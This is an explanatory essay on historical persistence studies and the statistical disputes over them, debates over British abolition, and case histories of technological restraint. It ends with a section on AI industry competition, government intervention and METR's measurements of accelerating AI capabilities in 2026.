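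Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) examines the mita, a forced-labour system that the Spanish ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Certain areas had to send one-seventh of their working-age men each year to the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica. Dell compared districts just inside the mita's boundary with districts just outside it, along a stretch where, according to MIT News, people on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition. About two centuries after abolition, household consumption was around 25% lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. Dell thinks the difference lasted because areas outside the mita had more large landowners, who gave those areas stable land tenure and encouraged public spending on things like roads.

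*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's proposal that ploughs fostered patriarchy by giving the men who used them more bargaining power at home. People have used ploughs for thousands of years, and the descendants of societies that relied on them still have less equal gender norms, even where hardly anyone farms. Alesina and colleagues estimate that traditional plough use accounts for 6% of the variation in women's participation in the labour force, 11% in the share of firms with female owners, and 3% in women's participation in politics (quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being*, 2024). Their instrument was the suitability of the land for crops that benefit most from ploughing. To separate inherited attitudes from local conditions, they also studied the children of immigrants to the United States, who share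 a country but have parents from different farming traditions.

The fourth study, Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), spans about 600 years. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while other towns left their Jewish communities alone. Towns with plague-era pogroms were about six times as likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, though such attacks were rare everywhere. These towns also gave the Nazi Party more votes, deported more of their Jews, attacked more synagogues in 1938, and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

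### What the people responsible wanted

The slave trades were mainly private, although governments chartered some of the companies and African rulers sold many of the captives. The merchants wanted profit, and many made it. The poverty Nunn measured was a side effect that the merchants did not need to intend or foresee.

The mita was a state plan, and for a while it achieved its purpose, since silver production at Potosí rose steeply over the next two decades. But Spain could not keep the plan working. *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (Abad and Maurer 2025) describes how some communities paid in silver instead of sending men, and others reported suspiciously many female births. Men who moved to a new community escaped the draft. Even if Dell is right that the mita did lasting damage, the Spanish wanted silver and did not plan to lower consumption in those districts in the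 twenty-first century.

Farmers took up the plough as an unplanned adaptation to their soil and crops. The pogroms are harder to classify because they were deliberate, but mobs, guilds and town councils decided on them locally. In Strasbourg, townspeople overthrew a council that had protected the Jews and burned hundreds of them in February 1349, before the plague arrived. Voigtländer and Voth treat a pogrom as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so the lasting influence may have been an older hatred that nobody had planned.

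There are better examples of plans that had their intended effect. In *Persistence*, a survey of this research, Voth (2020) describes Felipe Valencia Caicedo's study of the Jesuits, who put unusual effort into schooling their converts in South America. Some 250 years after the Jesuits were expelled, education levels are still markedly higher around their former missions, but not around Franciscan ones. East Germany's communist government also wanted to change what people believed, and after reunification East Germans favoured state support more than West Germans did. Voth points out that the East already had more communist voters and more working women before 1945, so the government may only have preserved an existing difference. Young East Germans' attitudes are also converging with western ones, which Voth expects to take one or two generations.

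### Lasting effects need not be accidents

An effect can last for centuries without being contingent, since it could have occurred in every rerun of history. The plough study uses soil and climate as its instrument for plough use. If soil and climate determined which societies ploughed, and ploughing changed the position of women, another run of history on the same planet would probably have produced much the same norms in the same places. To find contingency, researchers need cases where similar places developed differently.

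Voth describes work by Michaels and Rauch on Roman towns. Most of those in Britain collapsed after the legions left, and later towns often grew in better places, with access to rivers or the coast. French towns survived, and people kept building in Roman locations that no longer suited trade. This difference affected urban growth for centuries. The persistence of the French towns resembles the lock-in that increasing returns can produce, because each newcomer benefited from settling where others already lived. Davis and Weinstein, however, found that the atomic bombs hardly changed the distribution of people and industry in Japan. Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered, which suggests that geography, or whatever else had made these places attractive, could outweigh even an enormous shock.

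### Neighbours resemble each other

Suppose raiders attacked all ten villages in a valley, and the valley is poor today because it has bad soil. A researcher who counts the villages separately will find ten cases in which a raid preceded poverty. But the villages share the same soil and history, so they are closer to one case than to ten.

The economist Morgan Kelly criticised persistence studies on this basis in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019). He replaced the historical cause in 27 studies with spatial noise, a random pattern in which nearby places have similar values. In most of the studies, the noise commonly explained the present better than the real history did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly allowed for broad geographical trends in 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

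Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how large the error can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" one. The two values were unrelated, but each tended to be similar in neighbouring towns. The usual test found a significant link between them in 38% of trials, whereas a reliable test would have found one in about 5%. Neighbouring towns were so alike that the variance of an average was about 20.5 times what it would have been for unrelated towns, so the 250 towns provided only as much information as about 250 / 20.5 ≈ 12 independent ones.

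They then retested 30 well-known studies. They added a flexible control for geographical patterns and divided the map into a few large blocks, usually four, to allow for the fact that neighbouring places tend to be similar. Only two of the 30 results were still significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. The table gives p-values for the four studies above. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

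| Study | Original method | With simple geographical trends | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn, slave trades | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| Dell, mita | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Alesina and colleagues, plough | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Voigtländer and Voth, pogroms | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The Jesuit result was weaker, with a p-value of 0.51 after the full correction. History may still have had an effect. With only four blocks, an estimate must be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with about 2 in an ordinary large study, so the test will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly say the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

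### The replies

Voth, whose own study was among those Kelly criticised, answered the 2019 paper in his survey. He objected that Kelly had tested the first and simplest regression in each study, although later regressions controlled for geography. In a study linking Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia, random noise explained literacy better than Protestantism did 56% of the time in the simplest version, but only 1% of the time with the study's full controls. Voth also complained that Kelly had tested the pogrom study on Nazi votes alone, when results for the other measures of antisemitism were stronger. For attacks on synagogues, noise did better in only 2% of cases.

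The first objection was good, and Conley and Kelly answered it in their later paper by using regressions with the full set of controls. The second is still partly valid, because they again tested only Nazi votes. Several measures that agree are better evidence than one, though they are not fully independent if they all come from the same towns.

The two sides have since moved closer on method. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) that very strong similarity between neighbours produces false results even with the usual corrections. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) have published software to detect and correct this problem, described in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*. As Voth had said, the problem is not limited to history. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025)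 reviewed the papers that five top economics journals published in 2023 and found that the problem could affect 63 of the 131 observational papers.

Disputes about individual studies now often concern the historical sources. Leticia Abad and Noel Maurer assembled data on 500 indigenous settlements across Peru and found that forced labour reduced local populations at first, but that these populations recovered before independence. They found no lasting effect on literacy, roads or night-time lights, which they used as a measure of economic activity. They argue that the mita never had the clean boundary that Dell's comparison requires, because colonial provinces followed groups of people, and places with and without the draft were mixed together. Dell disagrees with their interpretation. Their study covers a larger area and more kinds of forced labour than hers, so it does not simply repeat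 her work. But her method compares places on either side of the boundary, so doubt about that boundary is a serious problem for it.

The pogrom study has held up better. Joseph Francis used large language models to recode its sources and argued that the findings were fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026), Voigtländer and Voth reply that he changed roughly 8% of the codings, many of them mistakenly, and that most of their results remain significant even with his data. Comparisons between nearby towns with and without pogroms give nearly the same results as before. Of the four studies, this one now has the best support, and Dell's faces the most serious challenge.

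### Did slavery end by itself?

Nunn's study concerns the slave trade, which no single merchant could have stopped, because another would have bought the captives. Britain nevertheless banned its merchants from the trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians have argued for decades about whether British slavery would have ended anyway for economic reasons.

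Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to finance Britain's industrial revolution, but that the West Indian colonies declined after American independence. In his account, the colonies produced too much sugar at too high a cost, and British manufacturers had no reason to keep protecting them from competitors. Williams accepted that the abolitionists worked hard, but he thought other historians had exaggerated their importance and that they succeeded when economic interests had come to favour abolition.

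Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title describes abolition as economic suicide. He used trade figures to show that the West Indies accounted for a larger share of British commerce in the years before 1807 than before the American Revolution. Britain had also just acquired fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana that planters wanted to fill with slaves. Drescher attributed abolition to public pressure. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, when very few people could vote.

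Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. These costs are hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain gave up something it no longer valued.

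In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asked why a British antislavery movement formed at all, since many British people had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. He argued that the American Revolution made the morality of the empire a political issue, and opposing slavery became a way to show that Britain, or a particular group within it, deserved respect. On this account, people chose abolition, but an accident of imperial politics gave them the opportunity. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, their slaveholders would have strengthened the West Indian lobby, and an attack on slavery would have looked like an attack on imperial unity.

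In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies on Brown's work and uses abolition as his main example of a contingent change in values. He thinks a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. Slavery was compatible with industry. American buyers were paying very high prices for slaves just before the Civil War, and German factories used millions of forced labourers in the 1940s.

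Historians still disagree about parts of this story. Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden have defended versions of Williams's argument, and Ryden points to a glut of sugar and low prices just before 1807. Others give more credit to the enslaved. The revolution in Haiti had shown that a slave revolt could succeed, and a revolt by tens of thousands of people in Jamaica in 1831 made slavery look dangerous to keep. Thomas Haskell suggested in 1985 that markets taught people to think about the distant consequences of their actions, and so helped to produce the humanitarians. If he was right, unplanned economic change encouraged abolition even though abolition cost Britain money.

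The timing elsewhere is also ambiguous. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark announced a ban on its slave trade in 1792, so slavery might have been ending regardless of events in London. But as with simultaneous inventions, these places shared ideas, and Quakers campaigned on both sides of the Atlantic. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. Brazil stopped importing slaves in the 1850s under pressure from the British navy, but kept slavery until 1888.

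Drescher's evidence makes it unlikely that economic decline alone explains the ban of 1807. A large, organised campaign overcame a profitable private interest, which is a strong example of deliberate steering. It is much less certain that slavery would have survived until today without that campaign, because other campaigns could have arisen later. If Nunn is right, stopping the trade did not undo its effects on the places that had lost the most people.

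### Why centuries do not add up to millions of years

The famous studies are a poor guide to how often the effects of historical events last, because researchers choose which events to study and journals prefer striking results. If economists compared 20 historical events with 50 modern outcomes, they could run 1,000 regressions, and about 50 would look significant at the 5% level even if no event had any lasting effect. Studies of events whose effects vanished are also less likely to become famous. Voth gives the example of witch-hunts. There are good reasons to expect that they had a lasting effect on attitudes to women, but he knew of no paper reporting one, and he suspects that the link cannot be proved.

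Statistical studies can also miss real effects. Comparing places within a country cannot reveal an effect that spread evenly across it. Abad and Maurer concede that forced labour may have harmed Peru as a whole, for example by strengthening discrimination against indigenous people everywhere. If an event changed the entire world, there would be no unaffected places to compare.

Most studies also measure the past once and the present once, with little in between. *On the persistence of persistence* used tax revenues to follow African states from 1900 to 2015, and found that neither population density nor the identity of the colonial power had a consistent effect on their institutions. Sometimes an effect returns because politicians revive an old memory. Austrian towns that Turkish armies had plundered in 1529 and 1683 were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. According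 to a study by Ochsner and Roesel that Voth describes, this changed after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union. A simple comparison of the attacks with recent votes would wrongly suggest that hostility had lasted for over three centuries.

The evidence gets weaker as the period gets longer. Comin, Easterly and Gong found that places with more advanced technology in 1000 BC are richer today. Voth finds this puzzling, because technology in 1000 BC is a poor predictor of technology in the year 0 or 1500, and because different peoples have since moved into many of these places. Conley and Kelly's full correction raised the p-value of Comin, Easterly and Gong's result from 0.002 to 0.23.

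Even a secure result over 600 years would be weak evidence about effects over a million years. If a gap halves every 300 years, a quarter of it remains after 600 years, which is large enough to measure, but less than a billionth remains after 10,000 years. Anyone who expects an effect to last for millions of years needs a separate reason to think something will stop it from fading.

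## Case histories of attempts to stop or redirect a technology

The ban on the British slave trade overrode a profitable private interest. People have also tried to stop or redirect particular technologies by banning them, keeping them secret or paying for alternatives. Barnett and colleagues claim that such efforts can only delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They think restraint is easy only when an alternative works about as well and costs little more. Case histories can test these claims, but the result depends heavily on which cases one picks.

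### How researchers collected the cases

Matthijs Maas has surveyed technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. At one count Maas had about 160 candidate cases, but warned that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, describes some of them. Many of the delays were unintended. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases involved a deliberate decision. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet, and nobody built the bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

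Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. This excludes projects cancelled to save money. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Ozone-destroying chemicals and human genetic engineering are on a longer list of plausible cases it has not investigated.

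Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, concludes from such examples that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

Both collections began with a search for restraint, so they cannot show how often restraint succeeds. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list the technologies that people seriously tried to stop, without knowing how each attempt ended. Maas argues that restraint is more common than it appears, because people remember the weapons that got built and mostly forget the cancelled ones, and because historians may wrongly assume that a cancelled project could never have worked. That is a good reason to think there are more cases than anyone has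 found, but the success rate is still unknown.

### Disputed cases

In 1900, electric, steam and petrol cars were roughly equal rivals in the United States, but by 1910 petrol cars dominated. Maas lists the electric car as a technology delayed by local culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Poor batteries would be a simpler explanation.

*The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) used data on more than 36,000 American car models to find out why manufacturers chose petrol. As Taalbi and Nielsen explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. The bigger problem was that most places outside cities had no electricity.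 Private utilities could not profitably connect most households, and the industry had long since settled on petrol by the time the New Deal brought federal loans for rural power lines in the 1930s.

Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that electric cars would have prevailed, especially in cities, if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts their market share at 68–79% in the 20-year scenario. These figures come from a simulation, which cannot include everything that a different car industry might have done. But if they are roughly right, nobody restrained the electric car. Utilities decided whom to connect for reasons unrelated to cars, and the timing favoured petrol. The outcome was then an accident, as Arthur suspected, but of a different kind from the one he had in mind.

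Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted guns without getting rid of them, and farmers kept many to protect their crops. Maas also lists this case, but as a 250-year ban. The shoguns could safely let their weapons fall behind because they had subdued their rivals at home and had little contact with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan quickly began to buy modern guns.

### Nuclear weapons

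The United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons less than a year after it first used them. In March 1946 a government committee proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make bombs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that violators would be certain to face punishment, which no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards.

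According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months. The United States would not give up its bombs without controls, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946 and went on building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. This is the commitment problem that Assadi describes, since whichever side disarmed or opened its laboratories first would have had to trust the other to follow.

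The Baruch Plan fits the rule, but nuclear weapons then spread to fewer countries than most experts expected. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make a bomb once it was able to. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 only nine do. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb.

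Other countries changed the incentives to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few countries to have them, and each could protect allies that had none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first, and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on stricter export rules. Governments later imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them.

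Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. About two-thirds of the 31 never acquired such weapons, but most of those that launched a programme did. Maas's statement that most nuclear weapons programmes were abandoned therefore depends on including countries that only considered one. The Belfer Center at Harvard names Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that took steps towards nuclear weapons and then stopped.

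This restraint applied mainly to new nuclear powers. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers together had some 57,000 warheads. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI estimates the world total at 12,187 in January 2026 and expects it to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreement for the third time in a row. Goodman attributes the deadlock to Iran in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). No new country has tested a bomb since North Korea in 2006, but that record depends on alliances and agreements that are weakening.

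### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol. According to Dugoua (2021), production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

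A country that stays out of an environmental treaty usually gains, because it benefits from other countries' restraint without having to limit its own activity. The Montreal Protocol reversed this incentive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join, and by threatening to ban trade with them in products made using those chemicals.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs with about a quarter of the world market, also stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the company's commercial interests helped to shape the agreement. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation could create a market for more profitable replacements. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading alternative by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

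DuPont had known about the alternative for over ten years without bringing it to market, which suggests that the industry would not have switched without the ban. Customers had no reason to pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal. By DuPont's own account, cited by MIT Technology Review, the company spent $500 million on developing substitutes in the few years after the agreement. Having a candidate substitute made the ban easier to accept, and the ban then gave companies a reason to turn it into a product.

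Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was making one of the banned chemicals again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Many of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

### Human cloning

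Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby since then. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding.

Grace considers human cloning and genetic manipulation notable because countries have barely pursued them, even though they could make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement against them. National law does have some force here, since a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human babies went to prison.

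Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a large advantage. This is a fair reply, because a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait more than twenty years to find out whether the clone had any talent for physics or interest in it. People who want a child can use fertility treatment or a donor. Restraint has held for about thirty years, but governments and most individuals have given up very little by not cloning.

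### Smuggled machines and published code

To protect its manufacturers, Britain began to restrict the emigration of skilled workers in 1719 and the export of textile machinery later in the eighteenth century. Foreign manufacturers had much to gain from the machines, and spinning by hand was no substitute. Customs officers could search a ship for machinery, but they could not detect what a passenger knew about building it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, less than twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843.

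In the early 1990s the American government classified strong encryption software as a munition, which companies could not export without a licence. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decode private calls, but few people wanted to buy it.

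Banks and online shops needed strong encryption. American software companies opposed the export limits because foreign rivals could sell better products. Barnett and colleagues say that the government's efforts to control encryption collapsed within five years. This is about right for the Clipper Chip, but the government did not remove most of the export limits until 2000. To comply with the limits, engineers had built deliberately weak encryption into web software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

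### Nuclear power and solar power

Several countries have restricted or abandoned nuclear power. Officials cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964 after local opposition, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year and fail to save 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Assadi adds that burning fossil fuels instead makes people ill, so they work fewer hours and need more medical care.

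Each government that gave up nuclear power could enforce its decision on its own territory, and coal, gas and imported electricity were ready substitutes. Cost was an obstacle to nuclear power as well as public opposition. Two reactors completed in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original estimate, although supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for part of such costs. France, China and other countries kept their reactors or built more, so the world as a whole has not given up the technology.

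Solar power shows governments speeding up a technology instead of holding one back. Drago uses renewable energy as an example of steering because governments paid for it before it could compete with fossil fuels. A solar panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. The price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Three doublings therefore cut it almost in half:

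0.8³ ≈ 0.51

A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Electricity customers covered the cost through a renewable energy surcharge that reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. The guarantee created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it.

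Solar panels therefore resemble the technologies in Arthur's model that improve as people adopt them, with the government subsidising the early adopters. The price curve doesn't prove that subsidies caused the whole fall in price, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers. Some people, such as those in remote places without a grid, bought panels without subsidies from the start, so panels might have become cheap anyway, but probably much later. Drago overstates the result by putting renewables at close to half of electricity production. In 2024 they supplied about a third of the world's electricity, and solar panels about 7%.

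### Testing the rule

The table applies the rule to the six attempts at restraint. The judgements about advantages and substitutes are rough, and people who didn't know the outcomes might have judged differently.

| Technology | Quick, overwhelming advantage? | Substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for some states | An ally's protection, for some states | Nine states have them |
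| CFCs | No | Yes, after further development | Production almost ended |
| Human cloning | No | Fertility treatment, for most purposes | No confirmed births |
| Textile machinery | Yes | No | Spread despite the ban |
| Strong encryption | Yes | No | Spread despite the limits |
| Nuclear power | No | Yes | Some countries gave it up |

CFCs, cloning and nuclear power fit the rule, but they hardly test its main claim, which is about technologies with overwhelming advantages. Textile machinery and encryption support that claim, but they were also unusually easy to copy, since one person could carry the design across a border in his head or on a disk. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can make only in large, expensive plants. Ease of copying therefore explains the difference between these cases about as well as the size of the advantage does, and there are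 too few cases to separate the two explanations.

All three technologies that offered large advantages already existed when governments tried to control them. These attempts show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but not whether the leading powers could have agreed beforehand not to build it.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. They fit the rule if it means only that somebody will build a powerful technology. Healey's remark suggested a stronger version, that every country able to build the bomb will do so, and the forecasts of the early 1960s to that effect were wrong. Barnett and colleagues' argument about full automation depends on something close to this stronger version, because they claim that any country that refuses to automate will quickly fall far behind. Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, and they remained rich and independent.

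A defender could answer that the bomb offered these countries no overwhelming advantage, since American protection was a good substitute or their neighbours posed little threat. That may be true, but few forecasters said it at the time. If defenders say it only afterwards, the rule is open to Drago's complaint that no example could count against it. To be testable, the rule would have to specify in advance which countries the advantage applies to and by what date their restraint should have failed. Barnett and colleagues say that one generation without cloning tells us little, but they don't say how many generations would count against their view.

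The rule also doesn't account for people's ability to create substitutes. Replacements for CFCs became commercial products after governments restricted CFCs, and solar panels became cheap after governments subsidised them. Twenty years of spending on an alternative may make it easy to give up a technology that nobody can do without today.

### When a delay is enough

These attempts could delay a technology, redirect it, or lead people to abandon it permanently. Redirection means that people meet the same need in another way, as when substitutes replaced CFCs, or that fewer actors get the technology, as with nuclear weapons. No case history can establish permanent abandonment, because someone could still develop the technology later. Someone could still clone a human, for example.

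A delay changes the very long run only if something permanent depends on what happens in the meantime. Grace complains that people treat any temporary delay as no delay at all, but for the very long run they are often right.

The delay may change who gets the technology first. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep their research on nuclear fission out of journals that German scientists could read. Germany surrendered in 1945 without a working reactor or a bomb, so a delay of a few years was enough to keep Hitler's government from ever having one. Secrecy may have contributed little to that delay, because Germany spent far less on the work than the United States did.

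A delay can also give people time to find a safeguard. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a way to make it safe. The probability that the safeguard comes first is:

- without a delay: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
- with a ten-year delay: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the technology would cause a permanent catastrophe without the safeguard, the delay prevents that catastrophe in about 24% of cases, even though the technology still arrives. The calculation assumes that work on the safeguard continues during the delay and doesn't require access to the technology. It also assumes that every developer waits. If only the more careful ones do, someone less careful may still develop the technology on schedule.

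Some of the harm from delay is permanent too. Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine earlier, or how many lives it would have saved.

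## Who steers AI development in 2026

The people who run AI companies talk openly about how free they are to choose what they build and how fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, writes that he thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But he also writes that commercial competition is driving a race to the bottom, and that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

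### A few companies and the money behind them

A few companies build the most capable models. In September 2026, President Trump persuaded six American companies to sign a pact on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Investors have paid for growth that mostly hasn't happened yet. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) that the two companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies, which own many of the data centres, were on track to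 issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. These companies have to repay that money whatever their managers think about the pace of development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

Governments can interrupt private AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. But the American government has much less control over Chinese developers. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. Airbnb and DoorDash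 are among the American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

AI development is therefore mostly private, and unplanned in the sense that London was, although governments sometimes intervene.

### How fast the models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, or growing roughly tenfold per year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed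 METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Part of this speed seems to come from AI itself. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would mean models building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

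These measurements favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to other work. AI models designed new tests for METR, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

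Government projects can move fast too, as the one that built the atomic bomb did, so rapid progress doesn't show that nobody is steering AI development. Companies' behaviour when they want to be careful is better evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic let METR's researchers see confidential material, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the stated reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition limited what the public could learn from an inspection that Anthropic had agreed to.

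### What companies do when they slow down

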